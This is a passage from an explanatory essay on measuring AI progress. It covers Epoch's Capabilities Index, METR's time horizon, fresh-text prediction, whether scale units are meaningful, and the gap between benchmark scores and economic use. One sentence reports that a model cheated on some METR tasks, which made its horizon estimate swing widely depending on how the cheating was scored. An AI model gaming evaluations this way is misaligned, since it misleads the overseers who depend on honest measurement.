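| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 2.61 |

The models stayed in the same order, and the largest change, for GPT-5, equaled about a month of progress. But the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank by about 6%. The estimated rate of progress fell much more, from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, partly because the longer period includes slower years.

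Epoch also fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to keep its index in a convenient range, so a change in the estimated gap between these two models changes every other model's index value. Suppose GPT-5 is 1 unit above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the underlying scale and a newer model is 0.5 units above GPT-5. The newer model's index value is then 160. If a refit widens the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to 1.1 units and the newer model remains 0.5 units above GPT-5, the newer model's value falls to 159.1.

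The values are also less precise than they look. In Epoch AI's table of frontier models, o1-mini scores 136.64, with a 90% interval from 132.97 to 138.02. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the interval covers more than four months of progress. A forecast question also has to specify which edition of the index counts. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores at the end of the year, unless their meaning has changed.

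### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a unit that people use outside AI testing. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long the task takes a person:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the model's horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and an illustrative slope of 0.6 succeeds on about 65% of half-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. If we require an 80% chance of success instead of 50%, the same model's horizon falls from 60 minutes to about 12.

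METR uses the same formula as the linked scale, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. On a linked scale, the difficulty of a test comes from the scores of the models that took it. METR instead measures difficulty by timing humans before any model tries the task. It could therefore replace every task in its collection and still report the horizon in hours, without needing a chain of shared models. The result is also easy to interpret, because employers and researchers already know what a four-hour task is.

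The time horizon depends on who was timed, though. On tasks from METR's own software, METR's engineers were roughly ten times as fast as outside programmers. If everyone timed had been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. The horizon is also measured on self-contained tasks with clear scoring, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day's work in an office.

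METR runs the tests itself, so its time-horizon measure doesn't need a community of users, only that METR keeps going and has enough long tasks. In 2026 it didn't have enough. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because a horizon longer than nearly all the tasks has to be extrapolated from the shape of the fitted curve.

A simplified calculation shows how unstable the extrapolation is. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, there are ten of them, and a model completes eight. With a slope of 0.6, the curve would fall to 50% at about 79 hours. If the model completed nine, the figure would be about 202 hours. With a slope of 0.9, the same two results would give about 47 and 87 hours. (The real fit uses all the tasks at once, which makes it steadier than this, but it has the same weakness.)

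Decisions about scoring can have an even larger effect. In 2026, METR's estimate of one model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. At the rate Ho and colleagues derive from their scale, about 7.6-fold growth in horizons per year, that difference equals more than a year and a half of progress.

METR could fix the shortage by adding longer tasks, and the older horizons would still be valid. But timing five people on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch and METR developed together, provides long tasks without this timing. A model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run, without seeing the source code. The developers can make harder tasks almost without limit by choosing bigger programs. On an Epoch AI podcast, Tom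 Adamczewski, who led the engineering, said that models could already rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines. He guessed that this would take an engineer several weeks without AI help, but called the guess extremely speculative because nobody had timed it. Without human timings, MirrorCode's tasks don't extend the scale in hours.

### Predicting fresh text

One evaluator could also keep the idea behind perplexity and replace the fixed text. Every few months the evaluator would collect news articles, scientific abstracts and program code written after the models' training ended, and measure how well each model predicts them. The score is

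bits per byte = total surprise in bits ÷ size of the text in bytes

A lower number of bits per byte is better, as with perplexity. Computers store text in bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes one byte. A text has the same number of bytes for every model, so this score avoids the word-fragment error in BERT-Large-CAS's Penn Treebank result. If a word and the space after it average six bytes, GPT-3's 4.36 bits per word on the Penn Treebank is about 0.73 bits per byte.

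Testing how well a model predicts newly published text greatly reduces the risk of leakage, since the model can't have trained on an article that didn't exist yet. The test also needs no question writers, answer keys or graders. Models soon reach 100% on a fixed benchmark, but prediction error has no known minimum at which the test would stop measuring progress.

However, a new text may be harder or easier than the previous one. Suppose the best model in January gets 0.80 bits per byte on the January text, and a new model gets 0.78 on the July text. The improvement seems to be 0.02. But if the January model gets 0.84 on the July text, that text is harder, and the improvement is 0.06. The evaluator therefore has to run old models on each new text, so that shared models link the results. This is easy here because the evaluator can keep copies of downloadable models.

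Part of the 0.06 may come from more recent training data. A model that finished training in June has an advantage on July's news over one that finished the previous December, because its training data includes the names of new ministers and products. The evaluator could test each model on text written the same number of months after its training ended, but then the models would take different tests. Scores could also improve simply because AI systems wrote more of the text, since a model tends to predict its own style well, and so do models trained on its output.

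Chat models are the biggest difficulty, as they would be on the Penn Treebank, because chat training distorts the probabilities and developers of closed models often don't provide them. Estimating the missing probabilities by sampling many continuations and counting would take many thousands of samples at every position in the text, since a word with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about once in a thousand samples. Results from predicting fresh text therefore still depend on what developers release, though they depend much less on a benchmark's popularity.

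Bits also don't measure what most people care about. At 4.36 bits per word, a 1,000-word article contains about 4,360 bits of surprise, spread over names, dates, phrasing and everything else. Suppose the article ends with a one-word answer to a hard problem, and a better model gives that word a probability of 1 instead of 1/2. This saves one bit, or about 0.02% of the total, so a large advance in reasoning could barely change the score.

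### Whether the units mean anything

Critics of capability trends object that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. A higher score normally shows that one model is better than another at something, but claiming that progress has sped up requires comparing the sizes of two gains. That comparison makes sense only if a point at the bottom of the scale represents as much capability as a point at the top.

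The number of questions a test has at each level of difficulty can change how fast models appear to improve. For example, a test might have 100 questions at five levels of difficulty, and models might master one more level each year. If the levels have 10, 10, 60, 10 and 10 questions, the yearly scores are 10, 20, 80, 90 and 100, and the third year looks like a breakthrough. If the first level has 60 questions and the others have 10 each, the same models score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and progress seems to slow down after the first year.

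A linked scale corrects for differences in difficulty and slope, but it assumes a particular shape for the curve relating ability to score. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% each represent one unit of ability on a benchmark with a slope of 1. If scores instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first gain would be about three times as large as the second. When Ho and colleagues tried the straight line, it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the original curve, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. The data therefore don't show which curve has the right units. With many benchmarks of different difficulty, the choice should affect the gaps between individual models more than the broad trend.

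Epoch AI says its scale is linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean a sevenfold yearly increase in the horizon in hours.

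The same improvement can look very different in hours and in doublings. METR estimated a time horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In hours, the increase was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, which is good but not historic. Although hours are a real unit of human working time, a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable.

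Intuition is not a reliable way to measure progress either. Ho and colleagues' scale puts GPT-3 at about 1.0, GPT-4 at 1.6 and GPT-5 at 2.6. The second jump is over one and a half times the first, but many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had got used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the data for older models are sparse. A critic would add that there may be no fact about which jump was larger.

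The dispute matters most for the claim that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found a break in April of that year, after which the frontier rose by 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. This increase, a factor of 1.95, was just below the threshold of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration. When they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so they recommend using it only to flag cases for further study.

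Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures to address doubts about any one scale, and finds a clear acceleration in several of them around the time reasoning models appeared. If the result depended on one scale's odd units, it should not appear in the other measures.

The argument is reasonable, but the measures are not independent. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as models that were good at them. If the newer tests separate these models more sharply than the older tests did, and the fit doesn't fully correct for this, several measures could show the same false acceleration. METR's collection also joins very short tasks to longer ones, which could have a similar effect. METR's horizon is now one of the 59 inputs to Epoch's index, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it was. Epoch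 also warns that progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have accelerated in the same way.

A good check would be to repeat the analysis with other plausible curves and with a fixed set of older and newer tests. If the bend still appeared in both cases, it would be hard to dismiss as an artefact. Forecasters can also avoid much of the problem by asking when a model will first complete a specific task, such as rebuilding a particular 100,000-line program. This requires no unit of measurement, and the answer is the same on any scale that ranks models correctly.

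### Benchmarks and economic use

Better units would still leave a gap between test scores and what AI does in the economy. Adamczewski said on the podcast that if someone had told him in 2020 that models would get about half of GPQA right, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than those that followed. GPQA's science questions are too hard to answer just by searching the web. His colleague Greg Burnham replied that a high score showed only that a model could answer self-contained questions of that kind, and that people had expected too much from it.

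Epoch AI's main explanation is that benchmark tasks are too self-contained. Its February 2026 report on benchmarks of economically valuable work, by Florian Brand and Burnham, concluded that progress on them would go along with economic usefulness but, for that reason, would not indicate full automation. In OpenAI's GDPval, one of these benchmarks, the model receives an assignment and the documents it needs, can search the web, and hands in a document, often just a text file. An employee would also have to find out what the client wants, get the documents from colleagues and deal with changes halfway through. Burnham quoted Brand's comparison with software engineering, where models that can fix self-contained bugs have changed how engineers spend their day without replacing them.

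Adamczewski thinks that people misreading results is only part of the problem. He suspects it is inherently difficult to capture the complexity of long, real projects in anything that can be scored, and expects benchmark designers to keep running into this. Burnham is more optimistic. He pointed to AI companies' growing revenue as a sign that benchmark progress did indicate something real, even if people were wrong about how soon the effects would come.

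Benchmark designers also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2016, few researchers expected language models to do paid work, so it made sense to build cheap, simple tests. Such tests are also the easiest for other groups to run, which probably helps them become popular. Tests based on realistic projects cost more. The Remote Labor Index uses real jobs from a freelance website, and people have to judge whether each result would satisfy the customer.

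Epoch's index includes GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents (a test of work in law, consulting and banking), but these are only three of its 59 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. A linked scale can continue after any one test falls out of use, but it can't measure work that hardly any of its tests cover.
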